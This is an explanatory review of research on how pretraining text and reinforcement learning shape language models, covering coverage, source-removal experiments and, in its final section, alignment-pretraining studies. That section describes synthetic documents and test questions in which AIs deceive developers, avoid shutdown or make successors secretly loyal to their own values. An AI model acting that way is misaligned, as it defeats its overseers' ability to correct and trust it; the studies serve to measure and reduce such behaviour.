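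In another path-finding experiment, the loss kept improving while coverage got worse. Each graph had eight intermediate layers of four nodes. Most nodes were dead ends, and there were four valid routes from start to finish. The training data showed one route per graph. In 90% of graphs, wherever there was a choice, the route took an even-numbered node in even layers and an odd-numbered one in odd layers. In the other 10%, it did the opposite. The prompt contained enough information to tell the two kinds of graph apart, but the calculation was too hard for the model to learn.

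A model in this position has to hedge. Simplify the task to two candidate routes, and suppose the model gives the majority route a probability of q on every graph:

| | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Cov_5 | 0% | 10% |
| Success with one attempt | 50% | 82% |
| Success with ten attempts | 99.9% | 96.5% |

Next-token training pushes q towards 0.9, which minimizes loss and gives better single guesses than an even split. But it also makes the correct route rare on a tenth of the graphs, so an even split does better when ten attempts are allowed.

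The experiment followed this pattern. The KL divergence fell throughout training. Coverage was best partway through, when the model handled both kinds of graph about equally well, and then got worse. The two measures predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N.

The coverage profile of a real base model can't be computed directly, because nobody knows the true probabilities of web text. Chen and colleagues instead propose a tournament between checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. For each pair, they count how often one checkpoint gives a held-out example at least N times the probability that the other does. They then choose the checkpoint whose worst result against any other is best. On the graph task, this picked better checkpoints for best-of-N than choosing the lowest loss did. They built the task to make coverage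 and loss conflict, so the result doesn't show how common such conflicts are. Studies of real language models, however, have also found loss an unreliable guide.

### Whether better exploration can make up for a weak start

Because human judgements cost more than samples in RLHF, *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) counts the answers someone has to judge separately from those the model has to generate. It measures the base model's coverage as the largest factor by which the ideal policy raises any answer's probability. In the earlier example with β at 0.2, the factor is 60 for the model that starts at 1% and 146 for the one that starts at 0.01%. The factor cannot exceed exp(maximum reward/β), which is 148 here but about 485 million if β is 0.05.

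Online DPO repeatedly samples pairs of answers from the current policy and has them judged. It doesn't encourage unfamiliar answers, and in the worst case the number of judgements it needs grows at least in proportion to the coverage factor. The XPO algorithm adds a bonus for exploring. The number of judgements it needs depends on the accuracy required and the number of features describing an answer, rather than on the base model's coverage. However, nobody knows how to carry out XPO's optimisation efficiently.

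Foster and colleagues prove that good coverage is still necessary for efficient computation. Any algorithm in their framework must draw a number of samples at least proportional to the coverage factor, however it chooses which answers to have judged. Better exploration can reduce the number of judgements needed, but the algorithm must still draw many samples to find answers that the base model rarely gives. Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, is nearly optimal in both judgements and computation. It draws extra samples from the base model to narrow the search before asking for judgements. They also show that algorithms like XPO, which change only the training objective, cannot match it in a reasonable running time.

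Exploring one token at a time can further reduce the computation needed. If a model gives each correct token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.9, it writes the whole answer correctly only about once in 38,000 attempts. Under additional assumptions, an algorithm that can return to a partial answer and try different continuations needs good coverage only at the token level.

These proofs concern a simplified model in which training adjusts the weights on a fixed set of features. That resembles changing only the last layer of a network, whereas RLHF usually changes every layer.

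### Predicting gains from what the model already does

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the starting probability of a rewarded output matters. They rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation word for word. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.5% to 10%, and Qwen2-1.5B from 0.3% to 0.7%. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four, never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples and learned nothing. The researchers then tried supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning on the two smallest models. Fine-tuning raised their rates to 14% and 8%, and reinforcement learning then took both above 92%.

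Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measuring two properties of a model before reinforcement learning. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a practical number of attempts. Primitive coverage is how reliably it carries out each step when asked for that step alone. If both are high, training should make success more frequent. If the model can carry out the steps but almost never completes a solution, it has to learn to combine them. If it can't carry out the steps, it probably needs more supervised training first.

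The experiment used two operations on a string of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, with 9 wrapping round to 2. Test problems combined two to four operations, and only a fully correct solution earned a reward. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded, before and after the same course of reinforcement learning.

| Earlier supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
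|---|---|---|---|
| Moving only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Moving, then 300 combined problems | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| Both operations separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| Both, then 100 combined problems | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| Both, then 300 combined problems | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

Full-solution support predicted which models would improve. Every model that solved some test problems beforehand got better, and all but one of the others stayed at zero. The exception was Gemma after training on both operations separately. A developer looking only at the test problems would have predicted failure, because Gemma had solved none of the 150 in 64 attempts each. But a later check found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once.

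Primitive coverage was a much weaker predictor. Three models trained on both moving digits and addition performed each operation almost perfectly, but two of them learned nothing about combining them. Models trained on moving digits and then on 300 combined problems almost always failed at addition alone, but they used it in some complete solutions and improved a good deal. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that primitive coverage adds any predictive power.

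Even full-solution support did not reliably predict the size of the gain. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the one that started at 0.5% finished ahead of the one that started at 4.6%. The model with the lower starting score had solved slightly more of the problems at least once in 64 attempts (9.3% against 7.3%). This may have helped, but one pair of models is too little evidence to tell. All the models were small and the task was artificial, so it is uncertain how well such measurements would work for ordinary mathematics, and even more so for tasks like writing a helpful reply to a customer.

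### How training can escape the simple picture

The formula for the ideal policy assumes that drift is measured from a fixed starting model, that each prompt is treated separately, and that the reward is given. Real training can violate all three assumptions.

#### Long training

If developers replace the frozen starting model with the newly trained policy and train again, the odds of a good answer grow by the same factor a second time. With β at 0.2, a good answer that starts at 0.01% reaches 1.5% after one full round and 69% after two.

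*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) shows how repeated rounds of reinforcement learning can amplify rare text. The models had to multiply a long list of 1s and −1s. Some training examples gave the running product at every step, and the rest gave only the final answer. The models quickly learned the step-by-step method and used it about as often as the training examples did. Otherwise they guessed, and were right half the time.

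Keeping only correct answers discards half the guesses and none of the worked solutions, so the odds of a worked solution double in every round. Once the share of worked solutions passes a third, a model that always picks its most probable next token will work through the problem and get it right. A share that starts at 1% passes a third after six rounds. For a simplified model, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the method is efficient as long as worked examples are not exponentially rare in the length of the list.

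In experiments with 50-item lists, where a quarter of the training examples included worked solutions, the models' most probable answers were still no better than chance after next-token training on more than ten million sequences. Brief reinforcement learning then raised their accuracy to 100%. But the models had to learn to produce worked solutions before reinforcement learning could help. On seven-digit multiplication, with worked solutions in only 10% of examples, they never learned this, and reinforcement learning did not improve their results.

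#### Generalisation between prompts

All prompts share the same network, so success on one can change the answers to another. Gemma learned to solve nearly half of the digit-string test problems even though it had solved only a handful of training problems beforehand. The choice of prompts therefore matters. Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2026), in *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*, conclude that reinforcement learning works best with a large amount of data that is not too difficult for the pretrained model. Their theory treats reinforcement learning as a form of linear regression on final answers, with no sampling, so it does not cover how a model finds a good answer.

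Generalisation may also draw on pretraining text that the later training does not cover. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics problems, only 5% of which came with worked solutions. With reinforcement learning, the model quickly matched one fine-tuned entirely on worked solutions. It then kept improving, and its answers no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. The researchers suspect that it was using what it had learned in pretraining.

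#### Intermediate rewards

Partial credit gives the policy something to learn from before it has produced a complete solution. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model solved it in 3.9% of attempts before training and in 10.2% after training with a reward for the correct answer alone. When a second language model also gave credit for reaching any of five steps towards the solution, the success rate rose to 92.2%.

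The 10.2% also shows that the starting probability is not the only factor, because Qwen2-7B began at a similar level on the film quotation and reached 99.9% without partial credit. Intermediate rewards are not always enough either. When the researchers first trained the model to avoid the correct answer, partial credit raised its average reward, but it still never solved the problem.

Clay and colleagues call this an idealised setting because they trained on one problem whose solution they knew, so they could specify exactly which steps deserved credit. The graded scores of an RLHF reward model can also reward intermediate progress, but only if the reward model correctly ranks the poor and mediocre answers that come before good ones.

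## Experiments that add or remove a source of text

Researchers train models on text that differs only in one source, then compare the models to find out what that source contributes. Pretraining is expensive, so they have run few of these experiments, mostly with small models and one training run per version. They measure factual knowledge, language skills and toxic output much more often than helpfulness.

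### Leaving one source out of the Pile

The broadest test of this kind is in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023). The researchers sorted the 22 sources of the Pile, an open collection of text, into nine groups. They pretrained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on all nine groups and nine more models, each with a different group left out. They then fine-tuned each model on the same question-answering dataset, Natural Questions, and tested it on 27 others. They did no preference training.

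The table shows how each deletion changed the results, in percent relative to the model trained on everything.

| Group removed | Share of the Pile | Answering questions | Recognising toxic text | Producing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −4.8 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| Books | 6.9% | −2.7 | −1.3 | −6.2 |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | 6.9% | −1.4 | −1.5 | −5.2 |
| Biomedical papers | 14.9% | −1.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
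| Legal documents | 9.0% | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.3 | −0.4 | +4.2 |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Other academic papers | 12.9% | +0.2 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Social text | 1.2% | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

Common Crawl was the largest group, and removing it lowered the average score the most. Books were about a quarter of its size, but removing them lowered the average more than half as much. Removing code and mathematics, almost a fifth of the Pile, made no difference to the average, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern. Longpre and colleagues credit the variety of web pages and books, which cover so many subjects that they help even where a more specialised source exists. For example, removing Common Crawl lowered scores on academic questions by 5.9%, while removing the academic papers raised them by 2.2%.

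Each model was trained only once, and the detailed results suggest a lot of noise. All nine deletions lowered scores on common-sense questions. Removing biomedical papers lowered them by 5.9%, slightly more than removing the pages linked from Reddit. There is no obvious reason why everyday common sense should depend on biomedical papers, so the model trained on everything may have done unusually well on those questions by chance, which would make every deletion look harmful. The average losses for Common Crawl and books stand out from the rest, but changes of less than about one percent could easily be chance.

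The result for social text is weak evidence about forums, because the group was about 1% of the Pile and the forum pages in Common Crawl stayed in the training text when the researchers removed the group. News had no group of its own, so the experiment did not measure its effect separately from that of other web pages.

The three groups of text whose removal most reduced toxic output were also the three whose removal most hurt the model's ability to recognise toxic text after fine-tuning. Books in the Pile contained well-edited prose, but also more profanity and sexual content than the other groups. The 6.2% drop in toxic output from removing books is uncertain. It averages the changes on three tests, and most of it comes from a fall from 4.6 to 4.0 on a test about gender, race and religion, where the margins of error were 0.7 and 0.8. On the other two, scores fell from 88.9 to 87.4 after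 toxic prompts and from 45.4 to 43.5 after harmless ones.

### Protected books and newspapers in Norway

In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian rights-holders demanded compensation if developers used their works to train language models. The Ministry of Culture asked the National Library for evidence, and the library set up the Mímir project with two universities. The library had digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers, so the researchers could test a larger share of a nation's published text than anyone has tested in English. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) report the results in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*.

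The main comparison was between two models with 7 billion parameters, both trained from random weights. The base model was trained on 40 billion words of web text, Wikipedia, government reports, code and out-of-copyright publications. The extended model was trained on 82 billion words, of which 26 billion came from copyrighted books and newspapers. Much of the other additional text was in foreign languages, added to keep the balance between languages. Both models trained for 64,000 steps of 4 million tokens each, so the base model went through its text about three times and the extended model about twice. Across 28 tasks, including translation, summarisation and factual questions, the extended model scored 6.73% higher on average. Some of that gain may come from training on less repeated text.

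To separate the effects of the sources, the researchers trained copies of the finished base model further on different parts of the protected collection. The table gives the average change relative to the base model.

| Text used in the extra training | Average change |
|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Books originally in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.51% |
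| Nonfiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction books | −1.40% |

These models received 10,000 extra training steps, about 16% more than either the base or the extended model. No copy of the base model was trained for another 10,000 steps on its original text, so the comparison can't separate how much of the 6.37% is due to newspapers and how much to longer training. It also doesn't show that newspapers account for nearly all of the extended model's gain. Comparisons within the table are safer, because every model in it had the same number of extra steps. The model trained on newspapers did about 3 percentage points better than the one trained on nonfiction books and almost 8 points better than the one trained on fiction.

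The drop in scores from fiction may be due as much to the tests as to the novels, since none of the 28 tasks asked for a story or tested whether a model could follow a plot. The fiction-trained model produced the most varied text, and de la Rosa and colleagues call for benchmarks of creative writing. The fiction collection was also small, at 5.3 billion words. If the extra training steps were the same size as the earlier ones and used only fiction, the model trained on the same novels several times.

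Timing might also matter. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) estimated how far individual training examples move a model's parameters towards their final values. Across 18 training runs of the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, literary text contributed more early in training, and text about science and technology contributed more later. Mímir added fiction at the end. The estimate measures how parameters move, not what the model can do, so it is only weak evidence that the fiction would have helped more at the start.

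The Norwegian researchers also repeated the main comparison starting from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English. The difference between the base and extended versions became very small. They suggest that either a model already trained on a lot of text gains less from more text, or Mistral's undisclosed training text already included similar material. Either explanation would make the 6.73% figure less relevant to a developer starting from a large web-trained model.

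### News where other text is plentiful

English news is much harder to remove from a model's training text than Norwegian news, because other sites repeat it. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of respecting every website that now blocks AI crawlers. They trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models, each on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a web collection filtered for educational content. One model used the whole collection, one left out the sites that block AI crawlers, and one also left out 1,158 news publishers, which removed roughly another 4% of the tokens.

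Average scores on ten common benchmarks were 42.5, 42.8 and 42.6. Removing the news publishers also didn't lower scores on questions about political claims or facts that change over time. Fan and colleagues think republished articles and other sources filled the gap. Removing all the sites that block crawlers only cut the share of documents containing a long word-for-word match with the *New York Times* from 0.354% to 0.267%. The model trained without those sites was worse at rejecting facts altered to mislead it, which the researchers suspect is because the newspapers were missing.

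Removing these sites slightly reduced the models' specific knowledge. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions written from *New York Times* articles, the model trained on everything scored 28.9%, the one trained without the blocked sites scored 27.5%, and the one trained without any of the listed news publishers scored 27.3%. Small models may have had little such knowledge to lose, since even the much larger Qwen2.5-7B scored only 36.4%. FineWeb-Edu also contains less news than an ordinary crawl. The experiment is good evidence that a small general-purpose model can do without the major news sites, but weaker evidence about a large assistant that has to answer questions about events such as last year's local election.

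Fan and colleagues also tried adding the blocked text late, which resembles midtraining. They took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without it and continued training for another 100 billion. Adding news changed the score on questions from Reuters articles from 65.1% to 64.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding medical sites raised the score on one medical test from 61.4% to 63.0% and on a test of health and science facts from 44.5% to 46.9%. Specialist text seems harder to replace than news, perhaps because fewer websites repeat it.

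A Swedish experiment shows that the effect of adding news late in training depends on what other text is mixed in. In *Reading the News*, Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) continued training Mistral's Ministral 3 models on 14.6 million articles, or 8.5 billion tokens, from the publisher Bonnier News. They tested the models on writing headlines, opening paragraphs and summaries, identifying topics and the main people and places, and answering general-knowledge quizzes. Training the 3-billion-parameter model on news alone lowered its average score from 39.7 to 37.0. When code, English and general Swedish text each made up 10% of the mixture, the score rose to 41.5 instead.

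The fall likely occurred because the model forgot other things while learning to predict news articles. Journalism also can't account for all of the mixture's gains, because adding general Swedish text consistently improved quiz scores. Borggren and colleagues attribute that improvement to sources such as Swedish Wikipedia. Training on newspapers alone had helped in Norway, where the starting model had been trained on far less text than Ministral and therefore had less to forget.

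### Forum text

Evidence about ordinary forum discussion is scarce. Wettig and colleagues' mixture experiments changed many kinds of page at once. *DataDecide* (2025), a project that uses small experiments to predict which training text will work best, includes a more direct comparison. Its 25 sets of training text include the open corpus Dolma 1.7 with and without Reddit. For each set and model size, it trained and released three models from different random starting points. These repeated runs make it possible to separate a real effect of Reddit from chance, which the 2023 experiment on the Pile could not do for its social text.

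In the most detailed experiment with forum text, Li, Chen and colleagues (*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, 2025) added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, to C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. For each mixture, they trained two copies of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on 20 to 26 billion tokens.

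The base models produced more toxic text as the share of 4chan grew. They also became better at recognising it, and a moderate amount of 4chan slightly improved their scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Li and colleagues suspect that the forum added linguistic variety. The larger training set may also have helped, since they added 4chan without removing any C4 text.

The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic, either with a prompt asking for respectful language or with a technique called activation steering. For steering, they trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to find the directions that distinguish toxic from harmless text, then pushed the activity away from the toxic direction as the model wrote. Although adding some 4chan to the training text led the base models to produce more toxic text, it reduced the toxicity of the steered models. Adding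 too much made the steered models more toxic again.

A small simulation suggests why. A network has limited room to represent concepts, so a rare concept may share its direction with unrelated ones, and suppressing it will then damage them too. In simulated networks that had to represent twelve patterns in four dimensions, adding training examples of an underrepresented pattern reduced its overlap with the others. Results from Olmo-1B were consistent with this. Classifiers detected toxicity from the model's internal activity about one percentage point more accurately, on average, when the model had been trained with 25% 4chan data than when it had been trained without any.

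Longpre and colleagues had found a similar tension when they filtered C4 by toxicity. Their strictest filter, which removed 39% of the text, reduced both toxic output and the model's ability to recognise toxicity. It also lowered question-answering scores by 2.7%, though some of that may be due to having less text. Removing the *least* toxic 8% instead gave the best recognition of toxicity and raised question-answering scores by 1.7%. A quality filter that favoured text resembling Wikipedia and books improved most question-answering scores but also made toxic output more common.

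Li and colleagues also compared their approach with SFT and DPO, and report that it gave a better balance between low toxicity and general ability. This is a reason to keep some offensive text in pretraining if developers can steer the model, but it is not evidence that 4chan improves an assistant trained by RLHF. We can also infer little from it about a polite programming forum, because 4chan differs from C4 in tone and subject as well as in being a forum.

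### Replacing the web with old print

A more drastic design removes web text altogether. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a base model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, magazines, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The researchers chose the date because works published before it are out of copyright in the United States. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of web pages.

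The two models did about equally well on language understanding and arithmetic. The web model was clearly ahead on knowledge, but much of that test consisted of questions that would have made no sense in 1930. When the researchers removed those questions, the gap shrank by roughly half.

Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and a different mix of subjects explain much of what remains. Every page had to be converted from print, and older software makes many mistakes. One scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* turned "emerald green" into strings of stray letters and symbols. In controlled experiments, models trained on raw scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. If a developer finds scanned books less useful than web pages, the difference might therefore come from scanning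 errors rather than from the books themselves.

Talkie's training text contains no computer programs, so its attempts at Python test how far a model can go beyond that text. The researchers showed old-print models of several sizes a few example functions and gave them 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved far fewer problems than web-trained models, though the number rose slowly with model size. All their correct programs were one-liners or small changes to an example. In one case, the model had to reverse a cipher that shifted each letter forward, and it did so by changing a plus sign to a minus. Because the models had so many attempts, the test measures something close to coverage. The results suggest that removing web text makes useful code very rare but not impossible.

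Talkie beats its web-trained twin on text from talkie's own period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 866 questions from 187 works published mostly between 1831 and 1930. It scores whether a model gives the authentic answer a higher probability than the wrong or anachronistic alternatives. Talkie's base model did so on 44.0% of the knowledge and inference questions, compared with 34.1% for its twin. On filling in missing phrases or sentences, the scores were 39.5% and 18.2%. Some of the gap reflects style, because a web-trained model assigns low probability to old-fashioned wording even when the content is right.

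Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured the effect of style directly. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens dated between 1700 and 1913, more than 99% of them from library books. The table compares it with talkie and two web-trained models. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag tests everyday common sense. For the last column, the researchers removed HellaSwag examples that depended on modern life and had a language model rewrite others in 19th-century prose.

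| Base model | Parameters | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | HellaSwag in old prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% | 54.0% |

On the original HellaSwag, GPT-2 XL led TypewriterLM by almost 13 points despite having about a fifth as many parameters. On a version in old prose, its lead was about one point. A benchmark written like a web page evidently favours models trained on web pages, and the same bias probably affects other comparisons between sources. The bias doesn't explain every gap, since Qwen3-4B was well ahead of TypewriterLM in both styles.

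None of these comparisons isolates the effect of books. Replacing the web with old print changes the subjects, period, style and number of scanning errors all at once, and talkie was also trained on newspapers. The comparisons do show that a model can learn grammar, simple arithmetic and some common sense without any web pages.

#### Teaching an old-print model to converse

The talkie team also wanted an assistant whose conversational style did not come from modern chatbots. They took etiquette books, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias and collections of fables, turned them into pairs of requests and answers, and fine-tuned the model on these pairs. They then generated new prompts, such as requests for summaries or information, and trained talkie by online DPO, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging its answers in place of human labellers. On a separate set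 of prompts, the judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five. A final round of supervised fine-tuning used selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

Preference training can make a model much better at following instructions even if its pretraining text contained no chatbot conversations or web forums. But the higher rating shows only that talkie improved by the standards of the modern model that judged it during training. It also doesn't show how much the old manuals contributed, because the judge's preferences also shaped talkie's answers. For example, after this kind of training, an earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie answered in the numbered lists common on websites.

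Other tests of the tuned model gave mixed results. Luo and colleagues asked talkie to explain and date 719 historical events from before its cutoff. The base model answered 2.9% correctly and the tuned one 34.5%. Most of that increase probably comes from learning to answer the question, although the conversations with Claude may have supplied some facts. On Underwood and colleagues' knowledge and inference questions, the tuned model assigned the highest probability to the authentic period answer only 25.1% of the time, down from 44.0% for the base model. When talkie had to write its own answers to the same kind of question, tuning raised its score only slightly, from 20.3% to 22.6%.

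TypewriterLM had no preference training, and its fine-tuning examples were designed to keep modern wording out of the answers. Each answer could use only words found in a passage from before 1914, apart from a short list of function words such as "the". A modern model wrote the instructions for the first 1,000 examples, and TypewriterLM was then trained to write instructions for nearly 288,000 more answers. A language model helped choose which examples to keep in both sets, so some modern influence remained. On a different set of events, from before 1913, TypewriterLM's rate of correct explanations and dates rose from 0.9% to 6.2%. This gain is smaller than talkie's, but the two models also differ in size and amount of training text.

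### How much of the difference survives tuning

Some effects of the pretraining text persist through supervised fine-tuning. Longpre and colleagues pretrained models on versions of C4 collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then fine-tuned them on tasks whose data came from known years. Scores fell by about 0.4 points on average for each year between the pretraining text and the test data, and by 0.6 or 0.7 points on two tasks involving news. Fine-tuning on examples from the right year did not remove this drop.

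Mímir's researchers fine-tuned their main models on nearly 5,000 instructions written by research assistants. All of the models improved, and the gap narrowed between those trained with protected books and newspapers and those trained without them. The researchers suggest that such text may matter less as developers use larger instruction datasets. Their own dataset is too small to test that, since Tülu 3 used about a million examples.

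The Swedish experiment allows a similar comparison with a model that a company had tuned for public use. Borggren and colleagues first continued training the base version of Ministral 3 8B on their news mixture, using a method that restricts how its parameters can change. They then subtracted the parameters of Mistral's base version from those of its instruction-tuned version and added the difference to the news-trained model. The result approximates an assistant whose base model had been trained on more Swedish news. Scores are out of 100.

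| Test | Base | Base with news | Tuned | Tuned with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about Sweden | 20.6 | 42.2 | 25.2 | 38.6 |
| General-knowledge quiz | 60.1 | 71.4 | 57.8 | 67.0 |
| Opening paragraphs | 25.8 | 31.1 | 32.0 | 35.0 |
| Headlines | 18.4 | 21.3 | 29.3 | 29.8 |
| Topics | 72.8 | 68.9 | 71.9 | 70.5 |

The model kept most of the added knowledge, although its advantage on facts about Sweden fell from about 22 points to 13. The advantage in writing headlines almost disappeared, because Mistral's tuning had already taught the model to write them better than news articles had. This suggests that post-training can replace a source's effect on form more easily than its effect on facts. However, the evidence comes from one model, and the result depended on the training method. When the researchers let news training change all the parameters, adding Mistral's tuning lowered the average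 score.

RLHF could preserve, erase or enlarge such differences, but no study has yet tracked the effect of one of these sources through RLHF. A study could take base models that differ only in, say, their share of books, give each the same training on human preferences, and compare the resulting assistants. Talkie went through preference training, but with an AI judge, and the developers' Hugging Face page, talkie-lm, lists its web-trained counterpart only as a base model. *DataDecide*'s models would allow the experiment for Reddit, with repeated runs.

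Until someone does this, the evidence for including web text and books comes mainly from results on question answering, and the evidence for including news comes mainly from results on factual knowledge and on languages with little other text. No one has yet measured how much ordinary forum discussion helps an assistant. Average scores may also miss useful answers that a model rarely gives but that preference training could make common, such as a tactful reply learned from a novel or a forum thread.

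## Experiments that change the conduct described in the text

Besides facts, pretraining text contains descriptions of how people and machines behave, and a model may learn to imitate that behaviour. The best-studied example is text about AI itself. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes the concern that a model trained on internet discussions of AI risk, and on stories in which people lose control of malicious machines, may come to expect AIs to behave badly. If developers then tell the model that it is an AI, it could behave badly too, unless later training removes the expectation.

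### Four models with different text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and about 50 billion tokens in midtraining. The first model was trained on the text unchanged. For the second, a blocklist removed most documents about AI. It excluded any document that contained a term such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", or that mentioned an intelligent machine and also contained a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining text and 7.9% of the midtraining text, including a harmless news item about a university discussion of military AI ethics.

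The other two models were trained on all the web text plus extra documents, which made up about 1% of the total. Other language models had written these documents in the form of news articles, research papers, lectures and science fiction about AIs facing high-stakes choices. In one model's documents, the AI took the misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. In the other model's documents, the AI took the aligned action, often after considering the alternative.

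The test had 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from books, blog posts and podcasts about AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to its own values. The extra documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 "main" questions, and the researchers held out the other 1,503.

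All the models then went through the same SFT, on about 2.15 million conversations, and the same DPO. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. The last two columns use the main questions, first without a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) and then with a system prompt that describes the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. The table also includes versions that were trained on the documents only during midtraining, or only in a short stage after midtraining.

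| Text about AI | Base, main questions | Base, held-out questions | Tuned, no system prompt | Tuned, system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 34 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 28 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 21 |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 45 | 42 |
| Misaligned, after midtraining | 74 | 68 | 46 | 43 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 9 |
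| Aligned, midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 24 | 14 |
| Aligned, after midtraining | 1 | 1 | 15 | 9 |

Tuning narrowed the differences between the models but did not remove them. With the system prompt, the tuned model that was trained on aligned documents throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Adding the documents only at the very end of pretraining worked about as well and used less than a tenth as much synthetic text, so a developer could try this on an existing base model.

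Oddly, the model trained with misaligned documents throughout ended up at 21%, better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. That can't be the whole explanation, because adding misaligned documents late left the tuned models worse than the unfiltered one. The researchers also could not explain why the model given misaligned documents throughout improved sharply early in midtraining, while it was still receiving them at the same rate. They trained each version only once, so some of this may be chance.

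The aligned documents modestly lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability, from 49% to 45% when they appeared throughout training and to 47% when they appeared late. Instruction following did not change, but the score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, fell from 66% to 55%. Misaligned documents throughout training also lowered it, to 54%, so the drop probably had little to do with how the AIs in the documents behaved.

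### What the two-option questions measure

A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, as would one that always chose the first option, because the researchers presented every question in both orders. The unfiltered base model's 45% is therefore closer to indifference than to a preference for misbehaving. That model also had the strongest tendency to choose by position, which pulls any score towards 50%, so some of the gap between it and the filtered model may have nothing to do with text about AI. The late additions give cleaner evidence because those models started from the same pretrained checkpoint as the unfiltered one, and their scores of 74% and 1% are far from chance in opposite directions.

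The documents matched the test closely, with about 2,800 of each kind for every main question. The low scores on held-out questions show that the models had not just memorised answers. But the held-out questions covered the same field, came from the same question writer, and used the same two-option format, which the models had practised in midtraining.

Adding fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, worked much less well than adding the targeted documents. The targeted documents hardly changed the models' scores on a test of the "Big Five" personality traits. They also didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. The models seem to have learned mostly how AIs act in a certain kind of dilemma, and much less about good character in general.

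Ordinary training can also produce low rates of misaligned answers on these questions. OLMo-2 7B, an open model trained without the added documents, chose the misaligned action 8% of the time with the same system prompt. It differs from the experimental models in both pretraining and tuning, so the comparison doesn't show which was responsible. The safety examples used to tune the experimental models mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous user requests, while the test questions concerned deception and the pursuit of power. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch explains why the model with aligned documents got slightly worse after tuning. It may also have made the pretraining text look more important than it would be after better-targeted tuning.

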